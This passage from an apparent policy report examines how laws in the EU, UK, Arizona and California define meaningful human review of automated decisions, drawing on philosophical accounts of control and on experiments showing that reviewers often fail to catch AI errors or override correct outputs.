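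Article 22 does not specify how much a human must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated. The EU's data protection authorities, acting as the Article 29 Working Party, addressed this in guidelines they revised in 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person responsible for it must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

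Under the guidelines, a gate is therefore not enough, because a signature that never influences the result does not count as human involvement. If the benefits office's handlers must click to release every refusal and do so without reading it, the office has a gate but is still taking solely automated decisions. The guidelines are not binding law, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce Article 22.

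In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered which step counts as the decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank decided. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

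The judges worried that protection would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the agency would not have to explain its score and the bank could not explain a method it did not know. Under the ruling, the agency has still made an automated decision when a bank employee signs every refusal but nearly always follows the score. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a lender that departs from one score in ten cannot be sure whether the agency's score counts as an automated decision.

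In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) read SCHUFA and an earlier judgment on airline passenger records as linking human intervention to fair decisions. The passenger case supports that reading better than SCHUFA, which mainly settled who had taken the automated decision and deals less with what a good human decision involves. The EU's directive on passenger records requires officers to review each automated match individually "by non-automated means" before the police act on it, and in 2022 the Court held that member states must give those officers clear and precise rules for the review.

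A Commission proposal of November 2025 would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would keep the word "solely", so it would still leave open how much a person has to contribute for a decision not to count as solely automated.

### Closing an account, refusing a treatment

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human decision more explicitly. It covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, whose software allocates work and can lock workers out. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful, "shall be taken by a human being". The directive has no exception for consent or contract, so a platform cannot use its terms of service to make couriers agree to automatic deactivation.

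That sentence doesn't specify what the human has to know or read. A night-shift employee who confirms 200 deactivations from a list has arguably taken 200 decisions. Other parts of the directive make this practice harder to defend. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise and substantiated reply within two weeks. An employee who confirmed the list without looking will struggle to write that reply. The GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions also still applies, along with the guidelines on token involvement.

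The directive combines these exercise duties with an unusually strong staffing duty. Platforms must assign enough people to oversee their systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including to override automated decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. An overseer at a delivery platform therefore has explicit protection that a case handler in the benefits office lacks under the AI Act, whose drafters dropped similar protection.

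Platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect their workers at least every two years. If an evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or decisions that have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or ceasing to use it. This conditional duty to act on a pattern of decisions applies alongside the duty to decide each deactivation individually.

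Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies, so if a national parliament is late, a driver generally cannot enforce these rules directly against the platform.

American states have focused on health insurers, which use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, including a nurse's note or a program's output.

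The Arizona duty applies only to denials. An insurer may let its software approve operations without a doctor's review, because a mistaken denial can harm a patient's health, while a mistaken approval only costs the insurer money. The benefits office in the earlier example likewise required a signature on refusals and let grants go out automatically. The Arizona rule also gives insurers a mild incentive to approve doubtful claims, since each denial takes a senior doctor's time.

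### Two attempts to define a real human decision

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the idea of meaningful involvement into statute when it replaced the British version of Article 22. The new provisions came into force in February 2026. Under these provisions, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

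That factor measures how much the machine contributed. It doesn't specify what the reviewer must know, see or be able to change, although ministers can make regulations about which arrangements count as meaningful. The test has some of the flexibility of SCHUFA, since both depend on how much of the outcome the automated step actually determined. But the statute gives a bank little guidance on how to staff a review desk.

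The Act also lets organisations make most significant decisions without human involvement, though tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about any decision made this way, let them make representations and contest the result, and enable them to obtain human intervention. The British rule has thus moved from requiring a human decision in most cases towards requiring a human review for those who ask.

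California's definition is much more specific. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 and regulate "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses an output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the three things the rules require of a human reviewer:

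- to know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- to "review and analyze" the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- to have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

According to the law firm Kegler Brown, if a reviewer does not meet these criteria, the law treats the decision as made without human involvement. A lender with a well-trained reviewer who has full authority could still fall under the rules for a decision if that reviewer looked only at the score.

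But California does not require the lender to provide such a reviewer. Human involvement exempts a decision from the state's rules on automated decisions, but a business can still fully automate the decision if it notifies consumers before using the technology, explains how it reached a decision if asked, and in many cases lets them opt out. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply to businesses, so they would not cover a Californian benefits office.

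A business can avoid offering the opt-out by providing a human appeal instead. According to the National Law Review, the appeal reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and must examine the output and other relevant information. The appeal reviewer thus needs much the same powers as the original reviewer would have needed, but reviews only the cases that consumers bring. The law firm Ogletree Deakins adds that if a person takes part but does not meet the test, for instance because they lack authority to overrule the software, the notice to consumers must describe that person's role.

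The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the test before adopting it. The first draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisions, including by producing an output that served as a key factor in a person's decision. The agency explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it had limited the definition to the higher-risk case of no human involvement, partly to make things simpler for businesses and partly because commenters asked for closer alignment with other jurisdictions. It also removed insurance and criminal justice from the list of significant decisions and deleted language that would have had businesses evaluate, in their risk assessments, whether human involvement was needed.

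Since that retreat, California and the EU can treat the same decision differently. Suppose a lender's trained and authorised reviewer studies each file but follows the credit score in 98 cases out of 100. California's rules don't cover the lender, because its reviewer understood the score, analysed the file and could have decided otherwise. Under SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score has probably made an automated decision, because the lender draws strongly on it. The Californian test depends on the reviewer's powers and work, while the Court's depends on the score's effect on the outcome. Both tests can mislead, because a very good score deserves to be followed in 98 cases, and a reviewer who looks attentive may never depart from a bad one.

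### What the tests ask about the reviewer

These laws most often require authority and some form of competence. Authority is the easiest requirement to confirm, since an employer can write it into a job description. The GDPR guidelines and California's rules also call for the reviewer to consider relevant information about the case besides the score. Without it, a handler at the benefits office would have nothing to compare the score with.

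Independence of judgment is rarer and harder to define. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form a judgment alongside a machine and people who form it through the machine, as a surgeon does when operating with a digital image projected over the patient's tissue. The two groups can differ in their value as an independent check even if they have the same power to decide. This suggests that an Arizona medical director who reads only the insurer's automated summary of a patient's record would struggle to exercise independent judgment, even if the summary included no recommendation. The state's statute bars sole reliance on a recommendation, but a selective summary can steer a doctor just as effectively.

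None of the civilian laws sets a minimum time per case. The Platform Work Directive comes closest by requiring sufficient staff, which a platform with two overseers for a million couriers plainly does not have. The weapons directive has the clearest rule about time, and it applies to the design of the machine. An operator-supervised weapon must enable its operator to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Its designer has to work out how long a person needs to notice a problem and react, then build the system to leave that much time. A benefits office could use the same reasoning to decide how long to hold a refusal letter before sending it.

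| | Authority | Competence | Information on the case | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09** | Controls to activate and deactivate | Certified training | Clear feedback on system status | Enough to stop a supervised weapon before unacceptable damage | Not addressed |
| **GDPR guidelines** | To change the decision | Required | All relevant data | Not addressed | Actual influence on the result |
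| **Platform Work Directive** | To override | Required, with training | Not specified for account decisions | Sufficient staff | Protection from reprisals |
| **Arizona HB 2175** | Not specified | Medical director | Individual review | Not addressed | Independent medical judgment |
| **UK 2025 Act** | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not addressed | Extent of profiling |
| **California rules** | To make or change the decision | Must know how to use the output | Output and other relevant information | Not addressed | Own analysis |

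### Why the two kinds of duty run together

The duty to review in these laws includes a duty to give the reviewer certain abilities, which make up much of what the laws require. Under California's test, the reviewer must already have knowledge and authority before any file arrives, and the only act required is to review and analyse. The GDPR guidelines are similar. A bank could not satisfy either by ordering a clerk with no authority to read every file carefully.

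A law can require the ability to intervene without requiring anyone to use it. SB 1047 would have required a working shutdown switch, but a developer could have complied fully without ever using it. Suppose a trained and authorised handler in a benefits office approves 300 refusals in an afternoon without opening a file. The office may have met every requirement about the handler's powers, but under the GDPR guidelines it has probably taken 300 solely automated decisions. The duty to act still matters, even though the guidelines define it mostly in terms of ability.

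Such definitions can lead organisations to document reviewers' abilities and neglect the review itself, because training certificates and delegations of authority are easy to file, whereas "analysis" leaves little trace. Dropping the abilities from the definition would make things worse, however. The Platform Work Directive, for example, requires only that "a human being" make the decision, which would guarantee little without the accompanying rights to reasons and review.

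The overlap also affects suppliers. Most duties to review fall on the organisation that makes the decision, but its reviewers can interpret an output only if the supplier has explained it. The bank in SCHUFA could not have told the loan applicant how the score worked. California partly addresses this by requiring a business that supplies decision-making technology to another to pass on the facts the customer needs for its own risk assessment. Without such a rule, the customer has to negotiate for that information, and a small lender may not have much leverage. The AI Act has an advantage here because it requires the provider to make the output interpretable whether or not the customer asks.

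| Law and status in December 2026 | Who is bound | Kind of duty | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US Directive 3000.09** (reissued 2023) | The Defense Department, including commanders and operators | Capability and staffing; exercise for approving new weapon types | Design and use of a covered weapon; approval before development and before fielding |
| **California SB 1047, shutdown clause** (vetoed 2024) | Would have bound developers of the largest models and operators of computing clusters | Capability | For developers, the start of training |
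| **GDPR Article 22** (in force) | Organisations that control the use of personal data | Exercise | Every significant decision, unless an exception applies; a person's request under the contract and consent exceptions |
| **EU Platform Work Directive** (national laws due 2 December 2026) | Digital labour platforms, through national law | Staffing and exercise | Restricting or ending an account; a worker's request for review; an evaluation at least every two years |
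| **Arizona HB 2175** (in force since July 2026) | Health insurers and their medical directors | Exercise | A proposed denial based on medical necessity |
| **UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025** (provisions in force since February 2026) | Organisations that control the use of personal data | Exercise on request | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement, followed by a request |
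| **California rules on automated decisions** (compliance due 1 January 2027) | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Optional exercise, which removes other duties | A significant decision; a consumer's appeal, if the business offers appeals instead of an opt-out |

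## What is the case for requiring only the ability to intervene?

Lawmakers can make two arguments for requiring only the ability to intervene. The first is that people can control a process without ever using their power over it, though this holds only if overseers are disposed to act when something goes wrong. The second is that legislatures are bad at deciding in advance when somebody should step in. That is a good reason not to dictate what a reviewer decides, but a weaker reason not to require a review.

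### Control that nobody exercises

The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the idea of virtual control to explain why social customs last. Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, describes Pettit's main comparison, a ball rolling in a straight line between posts that would keep it on course if it veered but otherwise don't affect it. Pettit thinks self-interest works in a similar way. People mostly follow customs out of habit or a sense of what is fitting, and start weighing their own interests only when a custom harms those interests too much.

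In the benefits office, the team leader would correspond to the posts and the scoring software to the ball. As with functional oversight, the protection exists even if the team leader never has to change anything, so a law requiring a minimum number of overrides would not measure that protection.

Posts, however, work without anyone paying attention. Pettit also compares virtual control to a heating system that comes on only when a room's temperature strays well away from its target, and this comparison fits an overseer better. Such a system needs a boiler and a thermostat, and somebody must have switched it on. A capability duty can secure a means of stopping the software, which corresponds to the boiler, and a display that shows when the software is failing, which corresponds to the thermostat. It can't ensure that the overseer is disposed to act on what the display shows, which corresponds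 to the system being switched on. A team leader who would overlook a bad batch, or see it and do nothing, does not have virtual control, however good the stop button is.

Hindriks doubts that self-interest is really on standby, as Pettit claims. One of Pettit's examples is a golfer who reconsiders a club membership when the fees rise and then remembers that it is useful for business. Hindriks replies that golfers often compare fees before they join, so self-interest was probably at work from the start. With overseers, the worry is the reverse, that the supposed standby control is missing. In both cases, the ordinary course of events is little evidence of what is on standby.

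John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control in their work on moral responsibility. Agents have regulative control if they have real alternatives, and guidance control if they steer their own behaviour as free agents do, even with no alternative open to them. Fischer (1999) argues in *The Value of Moral Responsibility* that responsibility requires only guidance control. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, he and Ravizza give the example of a learner in a car with dual controls. The learner turns right, but the instructor would have forced the car to the right if the learner had tried to go anywhere else. The learner had no alternative but still steered the car. On their account, people have guidance control if their behaviour comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

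An overseer is like a driving instructor, who can redirect the car without steering it. Fischer's account makes responsibility depend on how people's own conduct comes about. Having an alternative does not settle that, so the fact that a stop button gives the overseer an alternative to letting the system run supports capability duties less than it may seem to. Overseers mostly leave things alone, and Fischer discusses such omissions in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*. Suppose two team leaders have the same stop button and each lets a batch of letters go out. One had checked the refusal rate, found it normal, and would have held the letters if it had doubled. The other was on the phone and never looked, so only the first left the batch alone for a reason.

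Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt guidance control to machines. They start from the debate on autonomous weapons, where "meaningful human control" became a common demand before anyone had worked out what it meant. They propose two necessary conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must have a "proper moral understanding", according to a passage quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study of physicians.

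Suppose the software sends every file with a gap in its income records to a handler because officials believe that nobody should lose a benefit over a missing document. The software then tracks the officials' reason. The tracing condition holds if at least one official or developer understands how the software treats such files and what is at stake for applicants. Neither condition requires a person to intervene in a particular case, so much of the control can be in place before the first application arrives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present their conditions as design requirements because they think ethical aims have the most effect while engineers are still shaping a technology.

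This supports laws on design, but not a law that requires only a button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being present and able to influence a system is not enough for control. A person may be able to affect only the less important parts of a process, or may have the job of pushing a button when a light goes on. Even someone whose actions make a substantial difference may be psychologically unable to respond in time, or may misjudge what the system can do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* similarly argues that adding a person is especially unlikely to guarantee effective control of systems that work at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities.

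The tracking condition also raises the question of whose moral reasons the system should follow, as the physician study points out. At a benefits office, the finance director, case handlers and applicants may disagree about how much proof of income is enough. Software that faithfully follows the finance director's view can still treat applicants badly.

Experts on military law and ethics disagree about whether control requires a human decision for each attack. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report, Roorda holds that NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve meaningful control, because people plan an operation and choose the means beforehand. O'Connell and Asaro insist that an operator must decide to start each attack close to when it happens. Roorda's view is more plausible where planners can foresee the situations a weapon will meet. If civilians may enter the target area after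 the planning is done, someone has to check the area again.

Baum and Laux write that the AI Act's standard of effective oversight requires "a genuine switch with the capacity and preparedness to be pulled". A manufacturer can install the capacity, but a person has to stay prepared to use it through months in which nothing goes wrong.

### How much of this can a designer supply?

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A designer can influence only the first two. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and link each one to the conditions it affects. Five of the factors are technical features, such as ways to intervene and understandable outputs, and these affect only causal power or epistemic access.

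Causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference, is the easiest for a designer to supply. Good design can offer more than a stop button. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a car that parks itself. The driver might pause it while preschoolers walk past, take over the steering for a while, or make the car turn further away from a tree. Afterwards the car resumes parking. In decision software, the equivalents are rejecting a recommendation, modifying it, or changing a threshold for the case at hand. These options matter because a handler who can only halt the whole system will hesitate to do so over one doubtful file. Working conditions can still remove causal power. Sterz and colleagues give the example of extreme time pressure, such as when an overseer has only a split second to press the button.

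Designers can also do a lot for epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see a risk and avert it. They can explain outputs, show what the inputs mean, or select the cases that most need a person's attention. Sterz and colleagues describe one method, conformal prediction, in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose from all possible answers.

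However, if the method's chosen probability is 95%, the right answer may be missing from up to 5% of the sets on average, and a person who can choose only from the set cannot correct those errors. If a set contains only one answer and that answer is wrong, no person sees the case. Oversight also depends on the overseer's own knowledge. A physician with long experience of a disease, for example, is more likely to notice that the software has misdiagnosed it.

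Designers can do little to ensure that overseers have self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Automation bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for people to give their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, they may fall into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A company that reduces its software's errors may therefore also reduce the chance that anyone notices the remaining ones. The company can let overseers slow the output down, but it cannot control whether they slept well or how long their shifts are.

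Fitting intentions depend even more on the employer. A recruiter who must both pick the strongest candidates and correct unfair rankings may find that the two tasks conflict. Some people in badly designed jobs even override correct outputs to feel needed. But designers have more influence here than the scheme suggests. Sterz and colleagues observe that overseers who must file a report after each override may let errors pass to avoid justifying themselves. The designer often decides whether an override brings up a form, and could require an equally short note for approvals so that agreeing is no easier than disagreeing. Sterz and colleagues present their factors as examples and say that some of the links still need considerable empirical research.

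If only designers have a duty, then whether the overseer is willing to act therefore depends largely on the employer and on luck. Training is the only factor in the scheme that helps with all four conditions, which is a good argument for adding a staffing duty. A law with both duties would still not require anyone to review a case. It would be close to what the AI Act requires in most situations, and it is easier to defend than a capability duty alone.

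### What makers cannot know

Product safety law applies to manufacturers, who cannot know every place where customers will use their products. A company might sell the same scoring software to 300 benefits offices. One office might have experienced handlers and few applicants, while another relies on temporary staff and has a months-long backlog. The company cannot sensibly decide for all of them which files a person should read. A regulator can also inspect one product more easily than 300 offices.

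The argument shows only that the maker is the wrong party to bear a detailed duty to intervene. An office that uses the system could bear one, because it knows its own staff and caseload. EU law already imposes duties on deployers, so it has no general policy of leaving users alone. Inspection is a more serious problem, since an authority with a dozen inspectors cannot watch thousands of workplaces. But a right to a human decision also lets the person affected complain, and an applicant has a stronger reason than any inspector to find out whether somebody read the file.

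### Rules that go out of date

A law that specifies when people must intervene may be written for software that no longer exists by the time the law applies. Herrmann gives the example of systems that predict when industrial equipment will fail. When a plant first installs one, it often raises many false alarms, and someone has to check each alarm before ordering a repair. A law requiring a second inspection after every alarm might make sense in the first months but waste engineers' time two years later.

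Herrmann adds that an organisation whose staff repeatedly have to intervene should reconfigure or replace the system. A permanent rule requiring intervention could make this less likely, because the supplier has less reason to remove a known fault once the law treats correcting it as routine work and the organisation has hired people to do it.

However, this is an objection to rules that depend on technical details. The Platform Work Directive requires "a human being" to decide on closing a worker's account, and that rule will still make sense whatever software the platform uses. The AI Act's duty to suspend a system when a risk appears doesn't depend on a particular technology either. Rules about equipment can become outdated faster than rules about people. For example, a stop button is useful on a factory robot, but it doesn't help a loan applicant whom software rejects in under a second.

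### Room for professional judgement

Skilled people often have good reasons to depart from a rule about when to act. In another of Herrmann's examples, a system warns a plant operator that a pump needs replacing. The operator keeps a spare ready and ignores the warning to find out whether the prediction is right. The operator may also raise the pressure fluctuation threshold for warnings, then check whether the system would still have given the alarm in past cases where it was correct. A legal duty to replace the pump at every warning would forbid the first test, so the operator would learn less about how far to trust the system.

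Professionals also see things that the software's data do not include. Herrmann describes a common assumption in research on human-centred AI that people decide better than machines when a situation is ambiguous or information is scarce. AI has improved quickly, so this is now less safe as a general claim. It remains plausible when only a person on the spot can gather the missing facts, such as an applicant's explanation of a gap in employment.

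Discretion over what to decide is different from discretion over whether to look. The plant operator exercised the first kind after looking at the warning and preparing in case it was correct. A capability duty allows both kinds, but professional ethics usually supports only the first. A doctor may choose among treatments but may not prescribe one without considering the patient's condition. Arizona's law on health insurers similarly requires a medical director to review each denial individually but leaves the medical judgement to that director.

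Herrmann's examples include both an ability to intervene and a duty to check. When software decides to reorder goods, a person "must be able to" review the order and change it. When software calls for a new pump, people "must check" whether the pump might really fail and whether the cost is justified. Herrmann wants intervention to be the exception, but calls the powers of review and intervention inseparable. Someone has to review the software's decisions to know when an exception has arisen.

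Overseers can also misuse their discretion to override a system. Sterz and colleagues mention a racist overseer of a university admission system who deliberately overrides outputs that rank people of colour highly. Requiring the overseer to read every application wouldn't prevent this, so the university would also need a check on the overseer's decisions.

### When more human work makes results worse

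A law that requires people to intervene more often may also lead to more mistaken interventions. Herrmann warns against making users permanently suspicious of AI, because they will then check it unnecessarily, and people and machines together will perform worse. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people overrode accurate or fair outputs because they trusted the system too little or themselves too much.

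The harm this does depends on how good the software already is. Suppose handlers review 1,000 proposed refusals and again catch 80% of the wrong ones. The table shows the break-even point, where their own mistakes cancel out their corrections, for two versions of the software. It gives results first with all errors weighted equally, then with a wrong refusal weighted as five times as bad as a wrong grant.

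| Wrong refusals proposed | Caught by handlers | Break-even, errors equal | Break-even, wrong refusals five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 1,000 | 40 | 40 of 950 correct refusals (4.2%) | 200 of 950 (21%) |
| 10 in 1,000 | 8 | 8 of 990 correct refusals (0.8%) | 40 of 990 (4%) |

When the software's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, handlers can make only about a fifth as many mistakes of their own before their interventions make decisions worse overall. A rule that improved decisions when it was passed can make them worse after an upgrade, even if the handlers work as before. But whether it does also depends on how much worse it is to refuse someone wrongly than to pay someone wrongly. An applicant refused by mistake may be unable to pay the rent, so a benefits office has reason to accept many mistaken grants.

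The argument is strongest against a duty to override, which almost no law imposes. A duty to review is milder, but it still gives reviewers more chances to reverse decisions mistakenly and takes time they could spend on harder cases.

Breast cancer screening provides some evidence on how much human work to require. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. For half of them, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of these images, two read those with the highest scores, and the radiologists could see the software's findings. The other women had the usual two readings without AI.

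Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results showed that using AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

A law requiring two human readings of every mammogram would have prevented an arrangement that found more cancers with less work. The trial is therefore good evidence that requiring more human steps does not always improve results, and that people's time can do more good if software helps direct it to the riskier cases.

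The trial is not evidence for leaving review optional, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. For most women, it compared one compulsory reading with two. It also added AI and removed a reader at the same time, so it cannot show what AI with two readers for every woman would have achieved. Its results may not apply to hiring either, where nobody can follow up rejected applicants to count the good ones the employer missed.

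### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for another danger of placing people beside automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of a complex system may similarly absorb the blame for its failure, even with little control over what happened, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

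One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. They received much of the blame, although the panel was misleading.

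A law that requires a named person to approve each decision could produce many such operators. If a handler signs 300 refusals a day based only on a score, the signature makes it easy for the city to blame the handler when one turns out to be wrong. But the handler may not be morally responsible by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, which requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that holding people legally responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control may be unfair and difficult to enforce in court.

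This is a serious objection to a bare duty to sign, but it also applies to a capability duty. The operators at Three Mile Island were easy to blame partly because they had controls they could use. A team leader who never pressed a working stop button is just as exposed, since the city can say that the law gave them every means of preventing the harm. A voluntary power may even be worse for the overseer, because the law doesn't specify how much checking is enough. A handler who was required to read the file, and can show that they did, at least has a defence.

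Legislators can reduce the risk by deciding who answers for a failed review. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal responsibility, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. A court could therefore hold the city liable for a wrongful refusal without finding that the handler was in control. The law could still require the handler to read the file and, like the Platform Work Directive, protect overseers from reprisals for doing their work.

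## When people can overrule an AI system, do they do so when they should?

People who are free to overrule an AI system often do so, but they are poor at choosing which outputs to overrule. In recent experiments, they let many errors through and reversed many correct results. Older cases from public services and road testing suggest that employers strongly influence whether anyone steps in.

### Recruiters and lenders

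The largest recent experiment comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants, deciding whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay.

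Some participants chose on their own. Others received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Neither system influenced them much. They picked the applicant with the strongest recommendation only about 55% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from choosing at random. EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the experiment, reported that overseers had largely ignored the advice.

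The advice still changed who got the jobs and loans. Without software, participants tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic system they discriminated against women and Italians, and with the fair system the bias against men disappeared. A recommendation that changes only a few choices can shift the overall pattern if it always favours the same groups.

The companion paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They overrode the fair system partly to pick the kind of candidate they already preferred, and they followed the generic system more often when it favored the same kind of candidate they did. They had full power to correct discrimination but often used it for other purposes.

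Their overrides didn't make them better at judging performance either. Bankers using the generic system got back an average of 110 points on a loan of 100, but would have got 120 by following every recommendation. Recruiters using it hired people who completed 60 sums, while the people it recommended completed 65. These gaps may overstate the system's advantage, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants on which to test it.

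Overseers in the experiment also faced a realistic conflict of interest. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, so rejecting a discriminatory recommendation could cost them money. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

People were far more compliant in an experiment at the University of Washington. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Four of the five candidates had equal credentials. Without AI, participants chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. According to *BiasLab* (2026), when the system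 was biased, they chose the candidates it recommended up to 90% of the time.

The difference between 55% and 90% is probably due largely to the tasks. When candidates are equally qualified, an overseer has no professional reason to prefer one, so even a weak recommendation can settle the choice. The European participants saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and many participants had firm views about which of these mattered. Software can therefore influence reviewers most when the file gives them little basis for a decision, and discrimination in a single case is also hardest to spot in that situation.

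### Doctors and software that fails

Medical experiments have the advantage that each case has a right answer. In November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues published *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a study of 48 German-speaking physicians and final-year medical students. Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers said the system had been 96% accurate in testing, then made it deteriorate. It classified 90% of the first ten sounds correctly, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

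At the start, participants were right about 81% of the time, less often than the software alone. They must have reversed between about 10% and 21% of its correct outputs, depending on how many of its errors they caught. In the last set, all the outputs were wrong, and participants overrode 58% of them, not much more than the 50% expected from guessing.

Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the software's. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so they could still hear what was wrong with a heart, but their confidence in those answers fell. After seeing the advice, some dropped a correct answer, and in the last set this group's final accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% led physicians to doubt themselves before doubting the software.

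Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the software had got worse. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable. A real system would rarely drop to 0% within one session, and a doctor on a ward would have the patient's other symptoms to consider. Doctors on a ward also face interruptions and fatigue, so it is not clear that a fault was harder to notice in the laboratory.

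People can still fail to overrule software when they are free to ignore it. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

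Physicians who saw suggestions without planted errors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians whose suggestions contained planted errors in three cases. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the second group got about 62% of them right. That would mean most physicians resisted the errors in most cases. They still made many more mistakes because of the software, even though they were trained and could have chosen not to use it.

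A doctor who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes a stricter measure of automation bias that counts only cases in which someone first reaches the right answer and then gives it up for the software's wrong one. It also cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from older clinical software raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26%.

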